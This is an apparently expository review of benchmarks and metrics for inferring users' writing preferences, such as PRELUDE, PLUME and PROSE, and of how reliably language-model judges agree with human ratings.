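In the 2024 rerun, an empty email description scored 0.25, higher than every learned one (0.07, 0.07 and 0.04). Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest this may be because the email preference sets overlap heavily. "Informal" in the set for personal problems is close to "casual tone" in the set for paper reviews, and two sets contain "professional". Three mention a closing, one of which asks for "no closing". A correct inference such as "leave out the closing" could easily be matched to "thankful closing" instead of "no closing".

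An empty description scores exactly 0.25 on emails because it is the same in every round, so it is always nearest to the same set and is right for one email source in four. Its score didn't vary between runs. In-context learning, which produces no description, also scores exactly 0.25 on emails in the 2025 rerun.

The learned descriptions scored far below 0.25, which is roughly the average we would expect if overlap only made the matches random. A likely reason is that a system's descriptions for one source vary little from round to round, so they keep matching the same set, whether or not it is the right one. The score then depends on about four matches, however many rounds there are. If each of these matches were random, all four would be wrong with probability $(3/4)^4 \approx 0.32$. An accuracy near zero is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions were bad.

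The other measures suggest that the learned descriptions helped. In the 2024 rerun, CIPHER-1's descriptions cut the average edit distance on emails from 30.50 to 13.61, and all three learning methods had slightly higher output grades than the empty description.

High accuracy on emails calls for the same caution. Under the same assumption of random landing, at least two of the four sources would match by luck about 26 percent of the time, giving an accuracy of 0.5 or higher. The summary results are more convincing. CIPHER-1's 0.79 in 2024 corresponds to roughly four of five sources, and at least that many would match by luck less than 1 percent of the time. Its summary descriptions almost certainly contained something specific to each source, though accuracy doesn't measure how much.

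Even on summaries, accuracy poorly reflected how much the outputs differed. CIPHER-1's accuracy was slightly higher than PREDICT's in 2024, at 0.79 against 0.73, a difference within the variation between runs. But CIPHER-1's summaries needed more than five times as much editing as PREDICT's.

The 2025 rerun only partly fits this pattern. On emails, PROSE had the lowest accuracy, 0.01, and the highest output grade, 1.10. On summaries, it had the best accuracy, edit distance and output grade. The PROSE paper still repeats the PREDICT paper's statement that the best-scoring descriptions don't produce the best output on either task. For summaries, that is true of BERTScore, where CIPHER-1 averaged 0.13 and PROSE 0.01, but not of accuracy. The empty description also no longer beat every learning method on emails, because CIPHER-5 matched it.

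The same method sometimes got quite different accuracies in the two reruns. CIPHER-1 went from 0.79 to 0.61 on summaries, and CIPHER-5 went from 0.07 to 0.25 on emails. Neither paper explains the differences.

Comparing the reruns with Gao and colleagues' original accuracies is harder still, because the preference sets differ slightly. The PREDICT and PROSE papers leave "direct" and "concise" out of the set for movie reviews. Without "concise", that set is less likely to be the nearest match for a description such as "brief" that a system inferred for a Wikipedia page. Accuracy on Wikipedia pages could therefore rise even if the system's inferences were no better.

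## Tests with known fractions of the true preference

When accuracy and output quality disagree, as they did in the PRELUDE reruns, either measure could be wrong, because there is no independent check on how good each inferred description was. In the PREDICT paper, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoided this problem by skipping the inference step. They gave language models known parts of the true preference and checked whether scores rose as the models received more of it. The PROSE paper repeats the experiment with more measures and recommends a different one.

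### The subset experiment

One of PLUME's users wants summaries of news articles to "adopt a step-by-step structure", "include a simile", "use ampersands (&) instead of 'and's" and "write in the style of a children's book".

1. List every subset of the true preference set, from nothing at all to the complete set. Four components have $2^4 = 16$ subsets: one empty, four with a single component, six pairs, four with three components, and one complete.
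2. Give each subset, word for word, to a separate copy of the writing model as its description of the user.
3. Have each copy write five texts. The proxy user, who has the complete set, either edits these texts or writes its own from the same documents.
4. Score each subset as a description of the complete set, and score the texts for how well they satisfy the complete set.
5. Repeat this for every document source, then calculate the correlation between the description scores $P$ and the output scores $G$:

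$$\rho_{P,G} = \frac{\text{Cov}(P, G)}{\sigma_P\, \sigma_G}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if they show no linear trend, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. A lower edit distance is better, so a good correlation for that measure is close to −1.

A model told about both the simile and the ampersands has a better description of the preference than one told only about the simile, and it should write texts that suit the user more. If the measures of description quality and of how well the texts suit the user both work, and the writing model follows its instructions, both scores should rise as the model is given more of the true preference. A weak correlation means that at least one of these conditions doesn't hold, but it doesn't show which.

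The right order is only certain when one subset contains the other. Otherwise, someone could reasonably argue, for example, that "write in the style of a children's book" alone captures more of this user's preferences than the simile and the ampersands together.

### How PLUME differs from PRELUDE

PLUME (Preference Learning from User Memos and Emails) keeps PRELUDE's two tasks and document sources, but Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues rewrote the preferences and changed how the user responds.

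Every PLUME user has four preference components, which give 16 subsets. In the tested version of PRELUDE, the number of components ranges from one for movie reviews (2 subsets) to six for news articles (64 subsets). If each subset counts once, the news user accounts for 64 of the 138 summary subsets, so the results for summaries depend heavily on that one user.

The sets within a task also share a pattern. In the summary task, each user wants a structure (such as headers or rhyme), something to include (such as rhetorical questions), something to use (such as semicolons) and a genre to imitate (such as a screenplay). The components of a set should overlap as little as possible, so no user in PLUME wants both old-timey radio and archaic language, because the radio style would already bring in some archaic language. PLUME also excludes contradictory pairs, such as emojis with a formal tone.

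PLUME also avoids components that a language model would satisfy without being asked. In the PREDICT paper, the oracle's emails scored only 0.62 points higher than the no-preference baseline's on PRELUDE, but 2.91 points higher on PLUME, on the scale from −2 to +2. Gröner and Chiou's simulation had the same problem as PRELUDE. When GPT-4o played someone writing for managers and CEOs, the baseline that learned nothing did about as well as the methods that learned from edits, evidently because GPT-4o's ordinary summaries already suited that audience.

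These rules make PLUME's preferences somewhat artificial. Few people want encyclopedia articles summarised as a rhyming screenplay with modern slang and semicolons, and the rules exclude some common preferences, such as a preference for clear writing. PLUME is therefore better suited to comparing measures than to estimating how much an assistant would help real users.

#### Writing instead of editing

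PLUME's proxy user writes its own text instead of judging whether a draft is good enough, so the system gets a demonstration to learn from every time. This also keeps the system's mistakes out of the user's writing.

The hot-dog summary shows how such a mistake spreads. The system had wrongly inferred a preference for "question answering style", so it wrote the summary as questions and answers. The user kept all four questions when revising it, changing "How is a hot dog typically prepared?" only to "How is a hot dog usually made?"

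Learning from the revision would reinforce the system's wrong guess. The error wouldn't show up in the edit distance either, because the user left the layout alone.

This is one example with a simulated user, but people may be influenced at least as much. Gröner and Chiou found that human participants often cut parts of the draft without rephrasing anything, which they see as support for the objection to editing. They add that having people write every summary from scratch would probably make the system less pleasant to use. PLUME's procedure is easy to run with a simulated user, but a product that asked people to write the text themselves would lose much of its purpose.

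### The correlations

The 2025 experiment compares four measures of description quality: nearest-match accuracy, BERTScore, Preference Similarity, and the description's length in characters. Preference Similarity is a language model's grade, from 0 to 4, of how alike the inferred and true descriptions are.

The table shows how each measure correlates with edit distance and PPCM, two measures of output quality. PPCM (per preference-component match) is the output grade from the PRELUDE reruns, in which a language model rates the output from −2 to +2 on each component of the true preference and the ratings are averaged. "No editing" is a version of PRELUDE with its original preferences, in which the user writes a separate text, as in PLUME. All correlations combine summaries and emails.

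| Description measure | Edit distance: PRELUDE | Edit distance: no editing | Edit distance: PLUME | PPCM: PRELUDE | PPCM: no editing | PPCM: PLUME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-match accuracy | −0.43 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | −0.43 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Length of description | −0.31 | −0.03 | −0.21 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Preference Similarity | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

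On PRELUDE, the two measures that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues prefer, Preference Similarity and PPCM, have a correlation of 0.42. This is no stronger than the correlation of −0.43 between PRELUDE's own two measures, which they call weak. The new pair has a clear advantage only when the user writes a separate text. In that setting, the correlation with PRELUDE's set of preferences is 0.46 for the new pair and −0.09 for the old pair, and on PLUME the correlations are 0.73 and 0.01.

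Removing the editing almost eliminated the correlation between accuracy and edit distance but barely changed any correlation with PPCM. That drop makes sense because a revised draft keeps much of its original wording, while two separately written texts can differ in most of their words, as the two haikus did. The new preference sets then raised the correlation with PPCM for every measure except accuracy. PLUME's stronger correlations therefore come mainly from its preferences rather than its change of procedure.

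#### Why accuracy stays low

Accuracy depends only on which preference set a description is nearest to. PLUME's sets have little in common, so a description with just one true component will usually be nearest to the right set. Suppose that descriptions made from the 15 non-empty subsets of the four components all count as correct, and the empty description counts as wrong. Accuracy would then be the same for one component as for four, but its correlation with the number of components would still be 0.52, entirely because of the empty description.

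The observed correlation with PPCM, 0.39, is lower than that. This is consistent with a measure that detects whether a description contains anything specific to the user but scores more complete descriptions almost no higher.

#### The claim about "every situation"

The full results in Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' appendix don't support their claim that Preference Similarity and PPCM have the highest correlation "in every situation". The appendix covers nine situations, with results for summaries, emails and both together in each of the three benchmark versions.

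The preferred pair is the outright best in only one of them, PLUME with both tasks combined. It ties with length on PLUME summaries (0.71) and with BERTScore on PLUME emails (0.79). In the other six, BERTScore or length correlates more strongly with PPCM than Preference Similarity does. On PRELUDE with both tasks combined, for example, the correlation is 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.42 for Preference Similarity. On PRELUDE emails, it is 0.43 for length and only 0.18 for Preference Similarity.

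The paper also states that PPCM consistently has the strongest correlations and edit distance the weakest. That holds on PLUME, but not for every combination on PRELUDE. For PRELUDE emails, accuracy has a correlation of −0.26 with edit distance and 0.18 with PPCM.

The low figures for PRELUDE emails may be due more to the preferences than to the measures. If even the complete preference barely improves the emails, random differences between texts can easily hide the effect of adding one more component.

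#### Two recommendations a year apart

In 2024, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues recommended BERTScore, which had a correlation of 0.76 with PPCM on PLUME. They made the same claim about "every situation" for that pair, and their 2024 results do support it. The comparison was weaker, though, because accuracy was the only other description measure they tried.

In the 2025 experiment, BERTScore's correlation with PPCM on PLUME was 0.68. The correlation hardly changed for emails (0.77 to 0.79) but dropped for summaries (0.76 to 0.65). The PROSE paper gives no reason for the drop.

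Preference Similarity's correlation was 0.05 higher than BERTScore's in 2025, but BERTScore's own correlation differed by 0.08 between the two experiments. Neither paper gives a margin of error for the correlations. The subset experiment is therefore weak evidence for preferring a language model's grade to BERTScore. The better reason is that BERTScore can miss a correct inference that is worded differently. The PREDICT paper had already pointed this out, and the subset experiment doesn't test it.

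### What the experiment leaves out

#### Paraphrases

Every description in the experiment copies its components word for word from the true set, which inferred descriptions rarely do. For example, when the true preference was "write in the style of a children's book", PROSE inferred "Write in a whimsical, playful, and narrative style using vivid and childlike imagery".

Copied wording is the easiest case for BERTScore because nearly every token in the subset has an almost perfect match in the true set. Precision stays high, and recall rises as the subset covers more of the true set. BERTScore's correlation would likely be lower than 0.68 on real inferences. A language model may handle paraphrases better, but the experiment gives no evidence on whether it does.

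#### False additions

The descriptions leave out true components but never add false ones, so a measure that ignored them would perform no worse on this test than one that penalized false additions.

There is some sign that the recommended measures are mostly unaffected by irrelevant inferred preferences. PROSE has a step that checks inferred components against the user's earlier texts and removes those without support. The removed components included "be concise and direct" and "include personal details about characters", neither of which the user had asked for. Without this step, average Preference Similarity was 1.43 instead of 1.49, and average PPCM was 1.02 instead of 1.07. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that the current metrics don't measure irrelevant preferences well.

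They argue that most of the removed components did little harm, because they either matched what the model does by default or didn't apply to the next document. An output measure should ignore a harmless addition. But PPCM could also miss a harmful one, since it only checks for the true components. If a user wants a tweet with emojis and the system also makes it rhyme, the text could still get full marks.

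#### Length

In this experiment, adding a component always lengthens a description, so more complete descriptions tend to be longer. On PLUME, the number of characters correlated with PPCM at 0.71, only 0.02 below Preference Similarity. Character count doesn't depend on meaning, so a high correlation here doesn't show that a measure captures what a description means.

PLUME's design also makes length more informative. Each user's preference has four components, so a short description is usually incomplete. On PRELUDE, the complete set for movie reviews is just "question answering style", so a short description can be complete. That may be why length reached only 0.37 there.

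When a system writes its own descriptions, their length no longer indicates their quality. PLUME's complete preference sets average about 120 characters. With GPT-4o, PROSE's descriptions averaged 447 characters for summaries and 532 for emails, but their Preference Similarity was only about half the oracle's. With Qwen2.5-72B, the PROSE variant without the checking step wrote email descriptions averaging 1,004 characters and scored 1.36 for Preference Similarity, while a variant that inferred the preference in a single step averaged 353 characters and scored 1.75.

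#### A language model's grades on both sides

GPT-4o assigns both the PPCM grades and the Preference Similarity scores, so PPCM isn't an independent standard of output quality. For example, GPT-4o may treat a tweet mainly as a text with hashtags both when it compares descriptions and when it grades texts, which would raise the correlation between the two scores.

This can't explain most of the correlation on PLUME, because BERTScore and length don't depend on GPT-4o's judgement and their correlations are close to Preference Similarity's. But it could explain Preference Similarity's small lead over them.

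*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) states that PPCM's designers verified that it correlates with human judgement. The human evaluation in the PROSE paper gives less direct evidence. People chose which of two systems' texts they preferred, and their choices agreed with the systems' ranking by PPCM, but the evaluation didn't compare people's grades for individual components with GPT-4o's.

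#### The writing model

A text may also fail to show a component that the model received. Subbiah and colleagues give a clear case of this, though they used steering vectors instead of written descriptions. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its writing towards a trait. They reused PLUME's preferences and PPCM, and steered two small models towards one to four traits at once. PPCM fell as they added traits, and with four traits most methods scored zero or below.

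In that setup, giving the model more of the true preference therefore made its output worse. If the subset experiment used a writing model like this one, even a perfect description measure would correlate poorly with PPCM. Giving written instructions to a stronger model works much better, and in the PROSE experiments the oracle averaged 1.83 out of 2 on PLUME. Still, the correlations depend on the writing model as well as the measures.

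The steering results also suggest that some of PLUME's components are harder for models to express than others. In the setting with tuned vectors, formal tone and words in capitals were among the traits that worked best in both models, and rhyme and screenplay style were among the worst. PPCM gives all components equal weight, so leaving out one that the model can't express anyway may hardly change the score.

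#### Three components or four

A single correlation is weak evidence that a measure can separate a nearly complete description from a complete one. A measure that counted components perfectly up to three, but gave four the same score as three, could never identify a complete description. Its correlation with the number of components would still be 0.97, because only one of the 16 subsets is complete.

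Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues knew how many components each model had received, so they could have reported the average score for each number of components. The papers give only the correlations between description and output scores. They show that accuracy tracks completeness less closely than the other description measures do on PLUME, but not that the better measures can be used to recognise a fully correct inference.

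### Tests with deliberate errors

Researchers in other fields test measures with a wider range of errors. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) covers machine translation, speech recognition and ranking. It damages a system's output, for instance by replacing a name, so the original should score higher than the damaged copy. A measure's accuracy is the share of pairs it puts in the right order.

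The result depends on the kind of damage used. One kind of error may confound one measure and not another, and the study reports that it is hard to find a kind that confounds none of them, so it combines several. The subset experiment uses only one kind of damage, the removal of whole components, which length happens to detect very well.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to measures of how realistically a program imitates a user. It checks whether a measure scores an altered session lower than the matching original, and whether the scores separate altered sessions in general from unaltered ones. The second check is harder because each altered session is no longer compared with its own original. It is also closer to what a preference benchmark needs, since someone who scores an inferred preference usually wants to know how good it is, not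 just whether it is better than a damaged copy.

*Less Is Personal* (2026) is closer in subject. It replaces some of the past records that make up a user's profile with another person's, either closely matched in content or picked at random, and also swaps whole profiles. An unchanged writing model then produces texts from each version. This tests whether the profile affects the output, but not whether a measure of profile quality would detect the replacement.

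None of these three studies tests measures of preference descriptions. A suitable test could start with a complete PLUME set and change one component at a time. For example, it could remove "use emojis", replace it with "use hashtags", or reverse it to "never use emojis". It could also keep all four components and add "write in rhyme", or paraphrase the whole set, which should not lower the score. Swapping one component for another of similar length would also reveal whether a measure mostly tracks length, because the description would get worse without getting shorter.

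## Grades given by a language model

PLUME recommends two grades, Preference Similarity for descriptions and PPCM for texts, and GPT-4o assigns both. GPT-4o also simulates the user, so the same model writes the demonstrations and grades what other systems learned from them. Neither grade includes any human judgement.

### What GPT-4o has to decide

For Preference Similarity, the prompt assigns GPT-4o the role of an experienced editor and includes both descriptions. GPT-4o analyses how they would affect a user's writing, then chooses one of five verdicts on how similar they are. For PPCM, GPT-4o gets the text and one component of the true preference, looks for passages that show or contradict that component, and chooses from a different set of verdicts.

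| Preference Similarity verdict | Grade | PPCM verdict | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely similar | 4 | clearly exhibits | +2 |
| very similar | 3 | somewhat exhibits | +1 |
| moderately similar | 2 | neither exhibits nor contradicts | 0 |
| slightly similar | 1 | somewhat contradicts | −1 |
| not at all similar | 0 | clearly contradicts | −2 |

The PROSE paper gives the order of the verdicts and the ends of both scales; the grades in between assume equal steps.

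The paper doesn't make clear whether GPT-4o compares whole descriptions or every inferred component with every true one. The oracle's average score of 3.87 suggests that GPT-4o compares whole descriptions. Most pairs of components in a PLUME set have little in common ("include a simile" and "use ampersands", for example), so averaging over all pairs would give even a perfect description a much lower score.

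PPCM asks its question once for each of the $K$ true components and averages the grades:

$$\text{PPCM}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(p_k, y),$$

where $y$ is the text and $g(p_k, y)$ is GPT-4o's grade for component $p_k$. GPT-4o sees neither the source document nor the user's own text. A summary full of factual errors could therefore get full marks.

For forum posts, PLUME's user wants headers and sub-headers, rhetorical questions, words in capitals and the style of a tweet. Suppose a system writes a short post with hashtags, two rhetorical questions and one capitalised word, but no headers. GPT-4o might give +2 for the tweet style, +2 for the questions, +1 for the capitals and −2 for the headers. PPCM is then (2 + 2 + 1 − 2)/4 = 0.75. A text that somewhat exhibits three components and is neutral on the fourth also scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The separate grades would distinguish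 the two texts, but the paper reports only averages in its results.

Texts written without any preference averaged −1.00 on PLUME, so GPT-4o often grades a missing component as a contradiction. A score of zero on this scale therefore doesn't mean that a system learned nothing.

### PROSE and its results

PROSE writes a draft from its current description of the user, compares the draft with the user's text for the same task, and revises the description. It repeats these steps for up to five rounds. Then it splits the descriptions from all rounds into components, and a language model grades how well the user's other relevant texts support each one. PROSE drops components whose average grade is too low.

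Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, and the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Each system saw five demonstrations per user. The table shows results averaged over the four models and five runs.

| System | Preference Similarity | PPCM: summaries | PPCM: emails | PPCM: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-preference baseline | 0.00 | −1.09 | −0.91 | −1.00 |
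| CIPHER-1 | 1.44 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| CIPHER-5 | 1.46 | −0.08 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| PROSE's prompts, single inference step | 1.34 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| In-context learning | 0.00 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| PROSE with in-context learning | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| Oracle | 3.87 | 1.71 | 1.95 | 1.83 |

In-context learning gets 0 for similarity only because it produces no description to grade. Its texts did best on preferences with a strong format, such as the tweet style, while PROSE did best where tone mattered more, as in "be sharply critical".

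The paper's headline claim is that PROSE improves on CIPHER by 33 percent. To get this figure, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues put PPCM on a new scale, with the no-preference baseline at 0 percent and the oracle at 100 percent:

$$\frac{1.07 - (-1.00)}{1.83 - (-1.00)} \approx 73\%, \qquad \frac{0.14 - (-1.00)}{1.83 - (-1.00)} \approx 40\%.$$

The gain between the two is 33 percentage points. About 21 of those points come from the prompts. The single-step version works much like CIPHER but uses PROSE's prompts, and it reaches 0.74. Repeated refinement and the check against other texts add the remaining 12.

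#### A near tie on one measure

PROSE and CIPHER-1 differ by only 0.05 on Preference Similarity but by 0.93 on PPCM, partly because the averages combine very different models. With GPT-4o, PROSE's descriptions scored 1.91 and CIPHER-1's scored 1.49. With the smallest Qwen model, PROSE's descriptions scored lower than CIPHER-1's, at 0.90 against 1.11.

That doesn't explain the small model's output, though. Its PPCM was 0.67 with PROSE and −0.17 with CIPHER-1, so the descriptions that GPT-4o rated less similar produced much better texts. PROSE's descriptions were also more than ten times as long, and the extra detail may have helped the writing model. If so, that detail did little to raise the Preference Similarity score.

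The 0.05 gap between PROSE and CIPHER-1 is also too small to mean much, because the grader's inconsistency can produce larger differences. The oracle's description is an exact copy of the true preference, so it should always score 4, but its average ranged from 3.84 to 3.95 across the four models and two tasks. For emails alone, the average ranged from 3.85 to 3.95, even though the compared descriptions are the same whichever model is writing.

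#### What the grades leave out

Irrelevant preferences in a description barely affect either grade. With the larger Qwen model on summaries, PROSE's check against other texts cut the average description from 937 to 628 characters, while Preference Similarity rose from 1.57 to 1.60 and PPCM from 0.97 to 0.99. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics have trouble measuring irrelevant preferences, and argue that most of the ones PROSE removed had little effect on the texts. But a user who wants to read or correct the unchecked description would have to deal with the extra third.

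Preference Similarity also doesn't show which component is wrong. "Moderately similar" could describe two correct components out of four, or four components that are all too general. PROSE's average of 1.49 lies between "slightly" and "moderately" similar, but can't be converted into a share of correct components.

Without a comparison between GPT-4o's individual grades and people's, the best available evidence on whether people would agree with GPT-4o's grades comes from similar judges in other work on personalization.

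### Agreement with human annotators

Researchers usually test a judge on a sample that people have graded too. Many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

A judge can agree very closely with people when it has a specific criterion to check. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a user's phone, compared a judge with people on 100 recorded runs. The two agreed on 95.7 percent of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), GPT-5 judged whether a system knew a user's preference and whether the system acted on it. Its kappa with the majority of three annotators was 0.91 for knowing and 0.84 for acting, on 100 judgements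 of each. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade the severity of errors from 0 to 5. Two annotators followed the same guidelines, and the weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.87.

PPCM's question resembles these, since GPT-4o checks for one stated component at a time. A component such as "use emojis" should be easy to grade, but "write in the style of a podcast" leaves more room for opinion, so the figures for style may be a better guide there. *CARD* (2026) compared a judge's ratings from 1 to 5 with people's and found a kappa of about 0.38, or 0.62 when weighted. Agreement was lower for strongly stylistic tasks such as paraphrasing tweets.

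Results vary more when the judge has to decide what would suit someone. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) collected 419 comparisons between two responses, made by nine graduate students in computer science. The judge agreed with the students' majority in 90 percent of cases. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked annotators which of two systems a given user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as an option. Two judges agreed with 59.0 percent of the ratings on average, but the annotators agreed with each other only 47.4 percent of the time.

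Such low agreement between people makes it hard to say how well a judge could do. *Puda* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of how well recommendations matched a user's preferences with ratings from eight people. Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the people's average. Reliability was 0.47 for a single person's ratings and 0.88 for the average of all eight. If each rating is a shared opinion plus random error, one person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.64 with the average of the other seven. By this rough estimate, Gemini agreed with the group somewhat less than one more person would have.

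In a small sample, the same judge can also look good or mediocre depending on who checks it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators independently reviewed 34 judgements about whether personalization had narrowed the range of useful answers. One annotator agreed with the judge on 33 and another on 24.

#### Grades that are too high

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) drew user attributes from real conversations with chatbots. Three annotators then compared generic responses with ones personalized to these attributes, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generic) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized). They gave 1,101 ratings in all. Five language models judged the same responses.

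| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every model rated personalization higher than the annotators did. Llama's ratings had the best correlation with the annotators' but were also the most inflated, so a judge can rank responses relatively well and still rate them much too high. The annotators' correlation with each other was only 0.325, which makes the models' correlations look less low.

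Zhang, Liu and August suspected that some judges reward a response for mentioning the user's attributes, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", even if the content is no better adapted to the user. Human ratings differed by only 0.03 between responses with and without such mentions. Several open-weight models favoured the mentions, while Claude penalized them by 0.39. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own responses also rewarded mentions more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90, though this is based on only five models.

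A second language model isn't a reliable check on the first. The same study asked people and models which attributes were relevant to a prompt. The five models agreed more with each other (average kappa 0.597) than with the people (0.300), whose agreement among themselves was 0.426. People marked about 20 percent of attributes as relevant, and models marked 40 to 60 percent. *iPrefBench* reports 95.9 percent agreement between two judges, which alone would be weak evidence that their grades are accurate, but it also includes a separate comparison with people.

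### Agreement with the user

Annotators who read about a user can be wrong about what that user likes. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by Spotify researchers, avoided this problem by having 47 users rate recommended episodes themselves. GPT-4.1 summarised 90 days of each user's listening history as a profile, then judged whether the same episodes fitted that profile.

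Over 277 ratings, the judge's AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. In 17 percent of cases, the judge rated an episode a good fit and the user didn't. The judge also compared two recommendation systems for each participant, and its results matched 31 of the participants' 47 verdicts (66 percent). A comparison based on similarity between text vectors matched 24. The judge declared one tie, and the participants declared eight.

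This is much weaker than the best results with annotators, but the task was harder. Participants said their ratings depended on things such as familiarity with the show and who hosted it, which a summary of listening habits may omit. PLUME doesn't have this problem because GPT-4o gets the user's complete preference, so PLUME's scores don't show how well a judge would do with a real user whose preferences are only partly known.

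A judge's verdict can depend heavily on the description of the user. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had language models compare answers to coding problems on behalf of four invented users. With the original prompts, one model's win rate over another was 0.03 when the judge had a beginner's profile and 0.91 when it had an advanced user's. Rewording the prompts without personalizing them changed these rates only slightly, to 0.06 and 0.93. A mistake in the profile could therefore reverse the verdict of a judge like these.

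### Judges that favour familiar text

Language models may prefer text that resembles their own. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language model's ratings with people's for stories written by people and by language models, with all information about the source removed. The model's ratings differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity and favoured the machine-written stories.

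PLUME allows a partial check for this bias, because GPT-4o graded its own writing as well as that of three other models. When every model had the true preference, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 1.69, and the other models' averages ranged from 1.68 to 1.75. For emails, GPT-4o averaged 1.97 and the others 1.93 to 1.95. GPT-4o evidently didn't favour its own texts much in this setting, although most of these scores are too close to the maximum for a preference to show clearly.

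The bias may also come from the demonstrations. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge or a related model. PLUME's systems infer preferences from GPT-4o's texts rather than training on them, and in-context learning copies the texts' style directly. If GPT-4o's tweets have a characteristic style, a system that picks it up could score higher with GPT-4o as the judge than with a person.

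Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) generated blog posts in the style of 50 real authors with Qwen 3 and judged them with GLM-4, a model from another company. The judge read ten of an author's posts, wrote five yes/no questions about traits of the author's style, and checked how many of those traits a new text had. It found 54 percent of the traits in texts generated from a profile of the author, but only 43 percent in other posts by the real author and 39 percent in posts by other people.

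Sawant attributes the result to the similarity between the judge's procedure and that of the system under test. Both read an author's posts and list the most noticeable features, and the system then writes a text that emphasizes them. A model trained to recognise authors gave these texts almost no advantage, and its scores correlated with the judge's at 0.013. PLUME is less exposed to this problem because its true components are fixed in advance, so the judge doesn't have to invent them. But PLUME's user and the systems that use descriptions are also instructed to "heavily emphasize" preferences, and real writers are likely to be more restrained.

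### Scales, wording and repeated grading

A judge that can distinguish two texts may still give them the same grade. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) had a judge rate how closely texts matched an author's style, from 1 to 5. Its accuracy was 55 percent on one collection of texts and 20 percent on another, mainly because most texts got the same rating and counted as ties. Asking the judge to choose between two texts worked better. Preference Similarity also has five grades, and unlike PPCM it doesn't average several grades for one item. Two descriptions of somewhat different quality could easily both be graded "slightly similar".

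Direct comparison has limits too. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, gave judges a reference text and two candidates, and asked which was closer in style. GPT-4.1 was right 96 percent of the time when the wrong candidate came from another author and a different kind of writing. Its accuracy fell to 81 percent when both candidates were the same kind of writing, and to 68 percent when a language model had written both, one with a sample of the author's style and one without. There, BLEU, which counts shared phrases, was right 63 percent of the time, not significantly worse than GPT-4.1.

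Accuracy may also depend on which model wrote the text. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy at attributing continuations was 67.7 percent when a GPT model wrote them and 84.7 percent when Llama did. For spoken language, the figures were only 33 and 50 percent.

Small changes in the procedure can affect a judge's answers considerably. Sawant found that a judge's answers about individual traits shifted when the same prompt also asked whether the author had written the text, so the final version asks the questions separately. The judge also attributed 50 percent of unpersonalized texts to the author when the writing prompt contained the first sentence of the real post, but only 22 percent when it contained a neutral summary.

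There is less evidence on how length affects these grades. In PROSE's results, longer descriptions don't necessarily get higher Preference Similarity, but those descriptions also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

A language model can give different results when it repeats the same judgement. Sawant had the judge extract traits three times for each of ten authors. The overlap between two lists averaged 0.22, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no traits in common. The choice of traits was therefore very unstable, but this doesn't show how often a judge's judgement of a fixed trait changes, which is what matters for PPCM.

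### Attempts to make judges more reliable

One remedy is to ask the judge how certain it is and keep only its confident verdicts. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) tested judges on real people's choices between two options. The best model was right 72.5 percent of the time on average, and the stronger models reached about 80 percent on the cases they were most certain about. Less capable models often estimated their own certainty poorly.

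Requiring two judges to agree has a similar effect. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the two judges agreed on 74 percent of the pairs, and on these they matched 83.2 percent of the human ratings. That figure excludes ties, which made up 22 percent of all human ratings, so it exaggerates the improvement over 59.0 percent. Both methods also leave the difficult cases unscored, and in a preference benchmark these could well include comparisons between a nearly complete description and a complete one.

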